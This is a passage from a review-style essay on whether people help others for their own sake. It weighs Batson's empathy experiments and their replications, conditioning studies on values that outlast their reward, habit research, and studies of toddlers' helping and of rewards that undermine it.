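Batson compared his search to the method of Sherlock Holmes, who eliminated the impossible and accepted whatever remained. This method works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. The Stanford encyclopedia suggests adding fear of divine punishment, since many people believe that God sees what they do and may punish them for refusing to help. Sealed envelopes wouldn't hide a refusal from such a God, so the experiment with Janet doesn't rule out this fear. But the fear would explain the results only if believers also expected worse punishment for ignoring people who arouse their pity. Researchers could start by comparing participants who believe in such a God with those who don't.

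A more serious gap concerns motives that are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Participants may have wanted, as an end in itself, to follow a rule about helping people in trouble. Batson recognised this possibility and called it principlism when the rule is a moral one, such as fairness. He said there was no clear evidence either way on whether people have such ultimate desires. According to the encyclopedia, cultures have a vast number of other norms, and people may want to comply with any of them for its own sake. Such a participant would resemble the mother who stands by her son because a mother must. An easy escape can't distinguish this motive from altruism, because leaving would both break the rule and abandon the person.

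Cialdini also complained that Batson tested the egoistic explanations one at a time. Perhaps people helped Elaine out of guilt and Janet out of sadness. Batson assumed that experiments so similar should have a single explanation. That isn't certain, but to explain the results separately, egoists would need a different selfish motive for each experiment, always one that the experimenters had failed to control for that time. This would complicate their theory, which they have often recommended for its simplicity.

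### Larger samples and weaker instructions

Batson's case also rests on small experiments. The two studies by Fultz and his colleagues had 22 and 32 participants, so they could detect only a large effect of secrecy. In 2018 William McAuliffe and his colleagues published an online study of 680 people that they had preregistered, recording their plans before collecting the data. They called their findings "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping. This is reassuring about the link, but it doesn't on its own show why empathic people help.

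Two of those researchers and Thomas McCauley then repeated the Janet experiment with 280 undergraduates (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024, *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*). Neither telling participants to imagine Janet's feelings nor keeping their decisions secret significantly affected helping. Participants who reported more empathy did help more, and the researchers called the replication partially successful.

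The part that failed was important because, if people randomly assigned to feel more empathy help more, the empathy is probably the cause. If people simply differ in how much empathy they report, those who feel more for Janet may also be more dutiful or keener to appear kind. The instructions are a likely reason for the failure. Reviews of many experiments suggest that telling people to stay objective lowers their empathy, but telling them to imagine another's feelings hardly raises it above its usual level. Some of the early results may therefore show what happens when people hold back their sympathy.

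Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) found a pattern that favours egoism. They gave 100 Japanese students 500 yen each to divide with a stranger, who in some cases had just lost 400 yen in a lottery. When the recipient would learn the giver's room number and the amount given, students gave an average of 318 yen to someone who had lost money and 192 yen to someone who hadn't. When the giver was anonymous, the loss made no significant difference (210 yen with a loss, 229 yen without).

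Those figures may not bear on Batson's hypothesis, though they seem to count against it. Students reported no more empathy for recipients who had lost money than for those who hadn't, and no more concern for their own reputations when they were identifiable. Yamamoto and Hashimoto suggest that the questionnaires missed feelings the students had. It is at least as likely that losing 400 yen, unlike being given electric shocks, arouses very little pity. If so, the experiment shows that people who feel no particular empathy are more generous to the unlucky when someone will know about it, which Batson never denied.

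Together, the experiments make it more likely than not that people sometimes want a stranger to do well for the stranger's own sake. The escape studies and Stocks's experiment are the strongest evidence, because they gave people an easier way to get the rewards they were supposedly after, and the most empathic people didn't take it. The evidence is weaker than it seemed in 1991, since the one direct replication with a large sample did not reproduce the effect of the instructions, and nobody has properly tested whether norms explain the results instead.

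### One decision about a stranger

This evidence concerns the aim of a single act. A participant met Elaine or Janet for the first time, felt sorry for her, and decided within the hour whether to help. The mother in Allport's example has been helping the same man for decades, often without any rush of tenderness. Batson (2009) says his hypothesis allows for sources of altruistic motivation other than empathy, so her settled devotion might be altruistic in a way his experiments did not test.

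The escape experiments also don't reveal where a participant's concern came from. One woman may have been born ready to pity people in pain, while another may have learned to because her parents praised her whenever she comforted someone. Both would offer to take Elaine's place, whether or not they could leave. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call an ultimate desire for another's good "non-classical" altruism if learning from reward produced it, and they say it carries a taint of egoism.

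The experiment also didn't test whether the concern would last. The women who volunteered to help Elaine had presumably felt good after helping people in the past, and the experiment did not repeatedly remove that satisfaction. A woman whose concern would vanish after a year without it could still have passed Batson's test. To test whether rewards support the concern, researchers would have to remove them many times and see whether the concern lasts. This is hard to do with a mother, who can always find some comfort in her son that nobody has thought to remove. It is much easier with a caged rat, because the experimenter controls when it gets food.

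## What do learning experiments show about values that outlast their reward?

When an experimenter stops feeding a rat for pressing a lever, the rat usually keeps pressing for a while. Whether that should surprise anyone depends on how fast a learned value ought to fade. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule in 1972, which Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes as one of the most common in models of conditioning. Let *V* be the value an animal gives to a signal, such as a light that comes before food, and let *r* be the reward that follows. After each trial, *V* becomes

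*V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

The part in brackets is the same learning signal that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire uses. The learning rate, *a*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each trial changes the value.

Suppose training has brought *V* to 1 and the food then stops, so that *r* is 0. Each trial now multiplies *V* by 1 − *a*. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 12 percent of the value is left after 20 trials. With a learning rate of 0.001, about 37 percent is left after 1,000 trials. If the mother in Allport's example learned this slowly from weekly visits to her son, the visits would still have more than a third of their original value for her after nineteen years without reward.

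Someone who watched only the first twenty visits would see a fall of about 2 percent and might well conclude that her concern needed no reward. As McClelland suspected, long persistence therefore doesn't prove functional autonomy.

Real animals don't follow the rule exactly. An extinguished response often returns without retraining when experimenters move the animal to a different chamber, or just after some time has passed. This wouldn't happen if extinction simply lowered *V*. The animal seems to have kept what it first learned. Rigoli says that nobody has yet established whether acquired rewards recover as conditioned responses do. If they do, Slote's test of extinction will be hard to apply to people, because a mother who stopped caring after years of cold visits might care again when she saw her son in a hospital bed.

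### Can a signal become worth having in itself?

In the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to use a slot machine that gave them a grape for every poker chip, according to Natural History's *Pick from the Past*. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) report that chimpanzees in such experiments respond to a token much as they respond to the food it buys. But as long as the machine still gives grapes, a chimpanzee may want the chips only to get them.

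Natural History also describes an animal called Trader, in a study that the Yale experiments inspired. He sometimes offered worthless chips, usually just after eating a lot of his favourite food. The magazine explains this by saying that he liked making a deal for its own sake. That may be true, but he may also have been too full to care which chip he handed over.

A better test is to make the food unappealing and see whether the animal will still work for the signal. John Parkinson and his colleagues did this in 2005, in an experiment that Rigoli discusses at length. Rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar solution. The experimenters then gave them the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the signal but no sugar, and the rats still pressed it.

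The rats seem to have come to value the signal itself, since pressing the lever was not an old habit and they were hardly pressing it for sugar they now disliked. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the miser, who still wants money when he no longer wants what it buys, and it bears directly on whether a means can become an end.

When animals repeatedly get a signal like this without food or another primary reward, they gradually stop working for it, so the experiment doesn't show that the new end can last without support. The rats' interest in the signal therefore resembles human concern as Garson's reinforcement hedonism describes it. Both can have an aim of their own and still depend on something else to last, which in the human case is pleasure.

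Through association, a signal can also gain value without ever being paired with the original reward or punishment. In 1972 Ross Rizley and Rescorla paired a signal with electric shock until rats feared it, then paired a new signal with the old one, without shocks. The researchers next presented the old signal alone until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared the new one. If they had feared the new signal only because they expected the old one to follow, that fear should have disappeared too.

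Rescorla got a similar result with food. Animals learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After he made the food unattractive, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the light was partly a means to food, whereas the tone had a value that no longer depended on food. If so, Hartley's theory unexpectedly implies that the affections furthest removed from a baby's early pleasures might depend on them least.

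The order of events matters, however. According to *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, if experimenters pair the two signals before either has any value, and only then pair one with shock, extinguishing the fear of that signal does weaken the fear of the other. Order also affects whether rats will work for a signal. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed a lever for a signal that had been paired only with another, already rewarding signal, but not for one whose companion became rewarding after the pairing. Perhaps, then, a son's smile could acquire value from the neighbours' praise only if his mother already wanted that praise when he smiled.

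Reacting to a tone also differs from wanting to hear it. Rigoli points out that nobody has yet tested whether animals would still work for a signal two steps removed from food after the food had lost its value. For signals one step removed, at least, there is some brain evidence that a signal's own value is distinct from the value it has because it predicts food. Experiments on rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suggest that this region links a signal to the food it predicts but does not represent the signal's own value.

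### Why dogs kept jumping after the shocks stopped

Richard Solomon and his colleagues reported the most famous case of persistence in 1953. They trained dogs to jump over a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that had been paired with electric shocks. Then they sounded the buzzer repeatedly without any shock, which usually reduces fear. According to the review *Avoidance learning*, the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had ended for good.

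The dogs' jumping looks like functional autonomy because it continued after the danger that taught it was gone, but they may still have been jumping purely as a means to safety. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out that the danger is gone, so as far as it can tell, jumping works as well as ever. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* makes this point about a strain of rats that become almost perfect at avoiding shocks.

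People who help in order to avoid something could be in the same position. A mother who fears feeling guilty may never refuse her son anything, and so never discover that the guilt would pass in an afternoon. She could help him for forty years, get nothing obvious in return, and still be protecting herself. A person who helps for praise, by contrast, will notice when it stops.

Avoidance does fade in some experiments. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that had received shocks they could not avoid. The experimenters then gave them a way to escape and turned off the shocks at the same time. Over the first 20 trials the animals escaped faster and faster, even though the shocks had stopped. They kept escaping for many more trials, but by about the 270th they were staying past the time when the shock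 used to come.

Ignorance does not always fully explain the persistence either. The rats that avoided shocks almost perfectly sometimes stopped responding by the end of a session without shocks, then responded again on the first trial of the next. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, experimenters trained rats for either 8 or 20 days to escape to a platform when they heard a tone. For the next four days, they blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks, so the rats could learn that it was harmless. The rats trained for 20 days remained more fearful and persisted in avoidance. These rats resemble a person with a phobia more than a devoted parent, and their fear gives no reason to think that they had come to value something new for its own sake.

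### Habits in rats and people

Gęsiarz and Crockett illustrate habit with the behavior of overtrained rats, which Christopher Adams reported in 1982. These rats continue an old action after they stop wanting its result, whereas Parkinson's rats took up a new action because they wanted its result. So the overtrained rats' behavior shows habit but gives no evidence that they have acquired a new end.

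The effect of overtraining has also been hard to reproduce in people, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) found in five experiments reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. If practice had created a habit, the students who had practiced more should have been more likely to keep protecting the safe wrist, but there was no evidence that they were.

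In another experiment, people pressed keys to earn popcorn and M&Ms. Those who trained for one day made about 2,100 presses on average, and those who trained for three days made about 11,400. Everyone then ate their fill of one of the snacks. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterwards, and the extra training did not change the size of the drop. The experiment was an attempt to repeat the one earlier study in people that had found a smaller drop after extra training.

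de Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Participants in all five experiments made some presses that no longer served any purpose. Healthy adults may be good at overriding habits when they are paying attention, and the training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, and some took as long as 254.

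Later results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to a fall in the reward's value. The most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised and earned more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding in about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about 30 to 50 percent of participants. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) did not detect habits with another standard test, in which responding begins to prevent the reward.

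None of these experiments involved anything like a mother's decades of practice, so they can't rule out that habit explains her help. But they do make it unsafe to assume that doing something thousands of times turns it into a habit. Everyday habits also seem to depend on familiar surroundings. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues mention, people who were used to eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. That kind of habit poorly explains why a mother who has always cooked for her son would find him a lawyer when the police arrest him.

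### How feelings change what an animal wants

Anthony Dickinson studied incentive learning, the process by which animals find out what a goal is worth to them. In one of his experiments, which Garson describes, a rat drinks sugar water and the experimenter makes it nauseous several hours later. The rat still goes after sugar water at the next opportunity, but the taste immediately makes it feel sick, and it quickly loses interest. The earlier nausea had set up an aversion, but the rat kept sugar water as a goal until it felt sick while drinking it.

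The psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed some of them until they were full. When pressing brought no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Rigoli explains that these rats had eaten this food only when they were hungry, so they had to try it when full to learn that they didn't want it. Allport had cited rats that kept performing a task when full as evidence of functional autonomy, but perhaps some of them hadn't yet learned that they didn't want the food when full.

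If concern for others works like this, a mother who lost her capacity for pleasure would keep wanting her son to succeed until she had seen him succeed, perhaps several times, and felt nothing. Garson grants that a traditional hedonist can also explain the result of the sugar-water experiment, so it can't settle whether she had wanted the pleasure all along.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking. Wanting seems to depend mainly on a dopamine pathway, and liking on receptors for the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals. Researchers can, to a considerable extent, change one without changing the other. According to Garson, some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, even though they don't greatly enjoy it and may know they don't.

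Gęsiarz and Crockett describe an experiment by Berridge and his colleague Mike Robinson in which rats normally kept away from a lever that signaled a very salty solution. After an injection that mimics salt deprivation, the rats approached the lever, sniffed it and nibbled it, although doing so brought them nothing and they had found the solution unpleasant. So an animal doesn't always have to enjoy something before it is drawn to a sign of it, even though the rats in Dickinson's experiment had to feel sick before they gave up the sugar water.

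Garson thinks that only pleasure keeps ultimate desires going. This would be wrong if wanting could last indefinitely without liking, but the rat experiments don't show that it can, since the rats' attraction began with an artificial bodily need and may end with it. Garson adds that nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it. Still, because wanting can separate from liking, it is less safe to assume that a mother who no longer enjoys her son will soon stop caring for him.

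### Goals, habits and reflexes in helping

Gęsiarz and Crockett apply this research to helping. They suggest that people sometimes help because of the consequences they expect, sometimes from habit, and sometimes because of inborn responses to signs such as another person's distress. They call the inborn responses Pavlovian because learning can attach them to new signs, as when a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell.

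Knowing that help is goal-directed doesn't tell us whether the goal is the helper's own benefit or someone else's. People share less when nobody will know what they gave, and they cooperate more in a repeated game when they expect to meet the other player again, so some of them clearly have their reputations or future returns in mind. But a mother who pays her son's rent because she wants him to have a home is just as goal-directed as one who pays it because she wants his thanks.

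The evidence for habitual helping includes an experiment in which donating did not increase the amount a charity received. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman told participants that the charity would get $10 in total, with the experimenter making up whatever they didn't give. Participants still gave away about 20 percent of their money. Gęsiarz and Crockett compare this with rats that press a lever for something they no longer want.

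The comparison is doubtful, because the participants were making an unusual choice in an unfamiliar place. They may have wanted the "warm glow" of giving, or to do what a generous person does, and either could be a goal they were pursuing rather than a habit. Gęsiarz and Crockett acknowledge that habits in other experiments hardly spread to new situations. The experiment does suggest that some giving isn't aimed at the recipient's good, since the charity would have received the same amount anyway.

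Inborn responses might explain how another creature's distress can matter before anyone has rewarded helping. In one experiment, monkeys refused to pull a lever that gave them food if it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Gęsiarz and Crockett suspect that human empathic concern began as parental care and spread to other people in need. They also think it is somewhat rigid, like a reflex. People who feel empathy for someone may favour that person over others in greater need, or cooperate with that person in a game even after he or she has betrayed them.

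That rigidity is weaker evidence than it seems, because love is also partial and forgiving. A mother who spends her savings on her own son's treatment, knowing that other children are sicker, may be acting on a deliberate desire for his good. But if Gęsiarz and Crockett are right, an inborn response might not need reward to last. Animals have kept approaching a food signal through thousands of trials in which approaching it made them lose the food. A reflex like this could have independence of support without aiming at anyone's good. It would count as concern only if it led the person to want the other to be better off, as Gęsiarz and Crockett think empathy sometimes does.

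### Learning from what happens to someone else

In most of these experiments, the learner receives the reward. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, studied how people learn when a stranger will suffer for their mistakes. They analysed data from 36 people, who each made 272 choices. On each trial, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one coloured zone about 70 percent of the time and to a different zone otherwise. The participant then made another choice, which led to a shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others, and the experimenters delivered a tenth of them at the end.

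The unusual transitions reveal how people learn. Suppose a picture that normally leads to the blue zone leads to the yellow zone this time, and the result is a shock. Someone who learns by trial and error, which researchers call model-free learning, will avoid that picture next time, but someone who uses a mental map of the task will choose it again, because that is the best way to stay out of the yellow zone.

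Participants used both methods, but they relied more on trial and error when the shocks were for the stranger. On a scale where 1 means relying entirely on the map, they scored 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves, mainly because they switched pictures more often after causing the stranger a shock. Lockwood and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the difference, since careless participants would not have reacted more strongly to the stranger's shocks than to their own.

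People can also learn from a stranger's gains. In *Differential Reward Learning for Self and Others Predicts Self-Reported Altruism* (Kwak, Pearson and Huettel, 2014), 102 people drew cards from decks that won or lost money both for themselves and for a charity that helps very ill children. Some decks were good for both, some for only one, and some for neither. The researchers modelled the participants' choices by applying the learning rule twice, once with *r* as the participant's own money and once with *r* as the charity's. By the third block of ten cards, participants on average favoured the decks that paid them, and by the fourth, they also favoured those that paid the charity.

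So *r* doesn't have to be food, money or praise for the learner. Arpaly and Schroeder would expect this, since on their theory another person's good can itself be a reward. But neither experiment shows that the participants valued another person's good as an end. They could have learned from their own guilt at shocking a stranger, or their pleasure when the charity won. Kwak and colleagues found that people who were happier about the charity's winnings than about their own tended to learn relatively better for the charity, which fits either explanation.

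Lockwood's results also don't show that people avoid harming others out of habit. Researchers often treat model-free learning as the source of habits, but de Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which it was unrelated to whether people kept working for an outcome that had lost its value. Lockwood's participants already disliked a stranger's pain when the experiment began, so it can't show whether they had learned that dislike through reward.

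### From a light to a person

Parkinson's experiment supports the association theorists' claim that something an animal didn't value before can become worth working for, and remain so after the reward that gave it value has been spoiled. It would be odd if rats could acquire ends this way and people couldn't. But a light is much simpler to want than a person's good. The rat only needs the light to come on, whereas a mother has to judge how her son is doing from his voice, his appetite, his letters and what his friends tell her.

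Reward might teach a mother to value signs of her son's welfare, such as his smile, without teaching her to value his welfare itself. If she valued only the smile, a forced one would satisfy her. If she cares about how he is, learning that the smile was forced will worry her, and so will bad news in a form she has never come across. Experiments with a single light or tone don't test for this difference.

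Rigoli says it is unclear how abstract values such as generosity could become ends through conditioning. The brain may work out what several concrete rewards have in common. Someone whose community has rewarded her for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents might come to value tradition itself, and then follow it in new situations. In the same way, a mother who has learned to value her son's smile, his clean plate and the end of his fever might come to value his well-being. Rigoli stresses that this idea is speculative and untested.

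People may also adopt ends from one another without any reward. In a study that Rigoli considers the best evidence for this, children aged three to five at first made no extra effort to earn small plastic discs. They then watched other children receive the discs, and afterwards did better at a task when they could earn discs themselves. But the children wanted the discs for themselves, much as McDougall's hungry man wants a meal of his own when he watches others eat. Concern for the other children would include wanting them to have discs too.

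## Do children learn to care because caring is rewarded?

Children begin helping people before anyone has had much chance to train them, although Allport thought that they start life completely selfish, and the egoist's argument from moral education assumes much the same. If children do start out selfish, they have to acquire any concern for others, and reward is the obvious way.

In experiments published in 2006 and 2007, the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop things out of reach or struggle with an obstacle while a small child watched. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that most 18-month-olds helped with at least one task without praise or reward, and that infants as young as 14 months also help spontaneously. Offering a reward made no difference at the time. In one experiment in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken,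 Hare and colleagues, 2007), infants and chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human whether or not they were rewarded.

Toddlers also help when they have little to gain socially. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), they help whether or not anyone is watching and whether or not the recipient thanks them. Children just over two will fix a problem for an adult who is facing away and hasn't noticed it. *Why help others* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment in which children aged two and a half could pull a lever that rewarded only themselves or one that also rewarded another child. Most chose to reward both, and when the children swapped roles, their choices didn't depend on how the other child had treated them.

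That kindness required no sacrifice, but some early giving does. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) found that 19-month-olds repeatedly handed tasty food to a stranger, and some did so even when the experimenters had delayed the infants' snack to make them hungry.

### Concern in the first year

Developmental psychologists long believed that babies can't feel concern for anyone until their second year, when they can tell themselves apart from other people. On this view, a baby who cries when another baby cries is simply upset. In 2013, Maayan Davidov and colleagues argued instead that babies under a year old sometimes look worried about someone in distress and try to find out what is wrong, without becoming distressed themselves. In a later study, they followed babies from three to 18 months old and reported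 signs of concern even at three months.

These signs are hard to interpret. Macmillan's *Prosocial Behavior*, a textbook chapter, notes that babies of about 8 to 14 months get upset at other people's distress, but questions whether this is sympathy. A worried face at three months is even weaker evidence. It may show that the baby has noticed something wrong, but she can't yet do anything about it, so we can't see whether she would choose to help.

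Another line of research asked whether babies prefer people who help. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the babies both, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that morality begins in infancy.

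Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, did not find the preference in a much larger test of 567 babies in 37 laboratories. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49.34 percent chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

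This result seriously weakens the claim that babies judge others by their kindness, at least in this experiment. It matters less for whether babies are kind themselves. A baby could want her brother to stop crying without having any opinion of the people who comfort him, and a baby who liked helpers might like them because they are useful.

### What parents add to early helping

Warneken and Tomasello argue that 14-month-olds have had very few opportunities to be rewarded for helping. Audun Dahl's research makes this less certain. He observed families at home and found that parents and siblings often encouraged babies to help, and thanked or praised them when they did. A toddler may therefore have been rewarded for helping many times before she takes part in a laboratory study.

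In an experiment published in 2017, Dahl and colleagues gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months some simple helping tasks, and encouraged and praised half of the infants. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more on several later trials without encouragement. The encouragement had no such effect on the older infants.

So encouragement seems to matter most when children first start to help. That could be because praise makes helping rewarding. It could also be because a 13-month-old doesn't always realise that the adult wants the pen, or that she is allowed to bring it, until someone encourages her.

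The association theorists could also reply to Warneken and Tomasello that, in Hartley's account, nobody has to reward a child for helping. She grows fond of other people because so many of her pleasures come from them, and even a 14-month-old has had more than a year of being fed and held. Early helping is therefore evidence against the theory that children help only after people reward them for it, but it is little evidence against the older theory that affection grows out of early pleasures.

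### Does the toddler want the adult to have the pen?

A child who picks up a pen and gives it to an adult may want the adult to have it. She may also like carrying things, want to join in, or dislike seeing a pen on the floor. These other motives are not particularly selfish, but they are not concern for the adult either. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) concludes that infants are "naturally altruistic", partly because they help without rewards and are unlikely to be thinking about their reputations. That rules out some selfish motives, but infants could still be helping because it is fun.

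Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2013) review experiments that tried to test children's motives more directly. In one, toddlers saw an adult harm another adult, who showed no emotion. The toddlers still looked concerned for the victim and were more helpful to her later. They can't simply have caught her distress, since she didn't show any.

Another experiment measured the pupils of two-year-olds, which widen when a child is aroused or tense. The children saw an adult who needed something out of reach. Some could help, some saw another person help, and some saw nobody help. Their pupils shrank about as much when someone else helped as when the children helped, but stayed wider when nobody did. If the children had mainly wanted to carry the object or take the credit, another person's help should have disappointed them.

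This is the best evidence here that toddlers care about the outcome and not just their own part in it. It doesn't show that they want the outcome for the adult's sake. They may want the interrupted task finished, or want relief from their own tension, which they had no way to get in the experiment unless the adult was helped.

The premise that children start out caring only about themselves is therefore doubtful, though nobody has refuted it. Even if children have some concern for others from the start, reward might strengthen it or extend it to new people. Two experiments from the 1960s and 1970s were meant to show that reward can produce something like concern.

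### Giving up sweets to make an adult happy

In an experiment by Justin Aronfreed and Vivian Paskal, girls of about six to eight each sat at a box with two levers. One lever sometimes gave the girl a sweet, and the other sometimes turned on a red light. During training, whenever the light came on, the adult beside her smiled, exclaimed with delight and hugged her. For comparison, some girls saw the delight but got no hugs, and others got hugs without any show of delight.

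Then the hugs stopped, and the girls could choose either lever. Pressing for the light now brought only the adult's delight. Most of the girls who had experienced delight and hugs together pressed for the light more often than for sweets. The other girls tended to choose the sweets.

Bryan and Midlarsky (1967), in *Training Charity in Children*, found a similar pattern with 160 girls in the first four years of school. The girls gave up M&Ms when an adult was warm towards them and also told them how pleased she was by the sacrifice. Neither warmth alone nor expressions of pleasure alone worked better than no training.

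Aronfreed interpreted his result as conditioning. Because the adult's joy had come with hugs, the girls now felt good when they saw it and would work to see it again. If so, her joy had become rewarding in the same way as the light was for the rats Parkinson studied, which kept working for it after they no longer wanted the sugar it had predicted. The result also looks like a step towards concern, because the girls were working for a sign that another person was happy.

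But perhaps the explanation is simpler, and the hugs made the girls fond of the adult while they learned from her delight what she liked. This would also explain why both were necessary, since girls who got only hugs might have wanted to please her without knowing how, and girls who saw only delight knew how but had less reason to do it. Reward would then have produced affection for the adult, rather than making the sight of joy pleasant in itself. Replacing the adult with a stranger could help distinguish the two explanations, because conditioned pleasure in joyful faces might carry over to the stranger but fondness for the first adult would not.

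In either case, we don't know what the girls ultimately wanted. They may have hoped for more hugs or enjoyed causing so much excitement. Even a girl who had come to value the joy itself might have valued only the smile and the exclamation. An experimenter could test this by telling the girl that the adult would enjoy the light in another room, where the girl would never see her face. A girl who wanted the adult to be happy would still have a reason to keep pressing.

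The experiment also ended too soon to show how long the girls would keep giving up sweets. A recent study of adults, described by USC Dornsife, found that people came to care more about someone whose happiness had become linked to rewards for themselves, and that the effect remained when the rewards stopped. But an acquired reward that fades slowly would produce the same result at first.

### Why sadness makes older children more generous

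In *Altruism as Hedonism* (1976), Robert Cialdini and Douglas Kenrick reported an experiment with three age groups, from children in the first years of primary school to teenagers in high school. Some participants thought about sad experiences and others about neutral ones, and then all of them had a chance to give something away in private. The youngest children gave slightly less after sad thoughts than after neutral ones, though the difference could have been chance. The teenagers gave significantly more after sad thoughts.

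An earlier study supports the result for young children. In *Affect and altruism*, Moore, Underwood and Rosenhan (1973) asked 7- and 8-year-olds to think about happy or sad things, then let them donate money while the experimenter was out of the room. Children who thought about happy things gave more than a comparison group, and those who thought about sad things gave less.

Cialdini and Kenrick explained the difference by what children learn. To a six-year-old, giving something away is mostly a loss. Later she learns that adults approve of generosity, so she gives when they can see her. After years of approval, she associates giving with being rewarded, and it feels good even in private. A sad teenager can therefore cheer herself up by giving, as someone else might by buying a new shirt.

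According to this explanation, the teenager has learned to find giving rewarding but has no independent concern for the people she helps. The sad memories had nothing to do with those people, who needed the gift just as much whether she was sad or cheerful. If she had been thinking only about their good, it is not obvious why her mood would change what she gave. But if she gives to feel better, she should give more when she feels worse, which is what happened.

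The result doesn't show that all her giving has this aim. The teenagers in a neutral mood gave too, and we can't tell why from the experiment. Sadness may also increase concern, since a 16-year-old who has just remembered being lonely might find it easier to imagine someone else's loneliness. A six-year-old might not make the connection. Teenagers also differ from small children in many ways besides how often people have praised them.

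Cheering the sad teenagers up just before they could give would be an ambiguous test. Their extra generosity should disappear if they had wanted a better mood, but it might also disappear if sadness had been helping them to sympathise. A better test would leave them sad but convince them that giving couldn't improve their mood. When psychologists did this with adults, using a pill that supposedly froze their mood, like the one in Cialdini's 1987 study, sadness no longer increased their helping. That favours Cialdini and Kenrick's explanation for adults, but it may not hold for teenagers.

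A teenager who gives for the warm feeling might get that feeling only because she cares about the recipient. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes a method that could help tell whether she gives for the feeling or for the recipient. Batson and his colleagues offered adults a chance to help a young woman, and told only some of them that they would hear afterwards how she was doing. A teenager who wanted the pleasure of good news should help less when she expects no news, while one who wanted the recipient to be better off should help about as much either way. A teenager who helps either way could still want the pleasure of having done a good deed, so a further test would let her give and then learn that the gift had been useless. If she cared about the recipient, she should want to try again.

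### What toddlers do when the toys stop

If reward makes children helpful, they should become less helpful when it ends, and children who never got a reward should help least. But Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, found that children who had received a material reward for helping later helped less than children who had received no reward in the study.

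An adult sat at a desk, dropped things such as pens and paper balls, and tried and failed to reach them. With one group of children, she held out a toy cube as she reached, and gave it to the child in exchange for help, saying, "For this, you get a cube." The children prized the cubes because they jingled when dropped into a machine. The adult thanked and praised the second group, and took the object from the third without a word. Once a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes and praise. To make helping less convenient, the experimenters also set up musical toys in the opposite corner, so the child had to leave them to help.

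There were 12 children in each group. This is how often they helped in the second part:

| What the child got for helping earlier | Trials on which the child later helped |
|---|---|
| A toy cube | 53% |
| Thanks and praise | 81% |
| Nothing | 89% |

The children who had never received anything helped most, though the gap between them and the praised children was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Warneken and Tomasello call the drop in the cube group an overjustification effect, in which rewarding people for something they already want to do makes them want to do it less afterwards. The researchers suggest that the children had come to see helping as "merely a means to some more valuable end", which is the reverse of the miser's story, where a means becomes an end.

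Ordinary extinction doesn't easily explain this. If the cubes had simply added to children's existing willingness to help, taking them away should have returned their helping to about the level of the children who got nothing. Instead, it fell well below that level. Still, 34 of the 36 children helped at least once after the rewards ended, including ten of the twelve who had been earning cubes. A student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), repeated the experiment with four-year-olds, and none of the rewarded children stopped helping.

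The figures apply only to toddlers who helped readily. Eight others wouldn't leave their parents, five never helped, and five more helped too seldom to reach the second part. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that a reward might do some good for a child with little inclination to help.

The experiment also can't show that the unrewarded children cared about the adult. Psychologists first found the overjustification effect in activities like drawing, which children do for fun. If toddlers brought pens to the adult because they enjoyed it as a game, the cubes could have reduced their interest in the same way. Intrinsic motivation is motivation that doesn't depend on a separate reward, so someone can be intrinsically motivated to help without wanting another person's good as an end.

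### Sharing after the gifts run out

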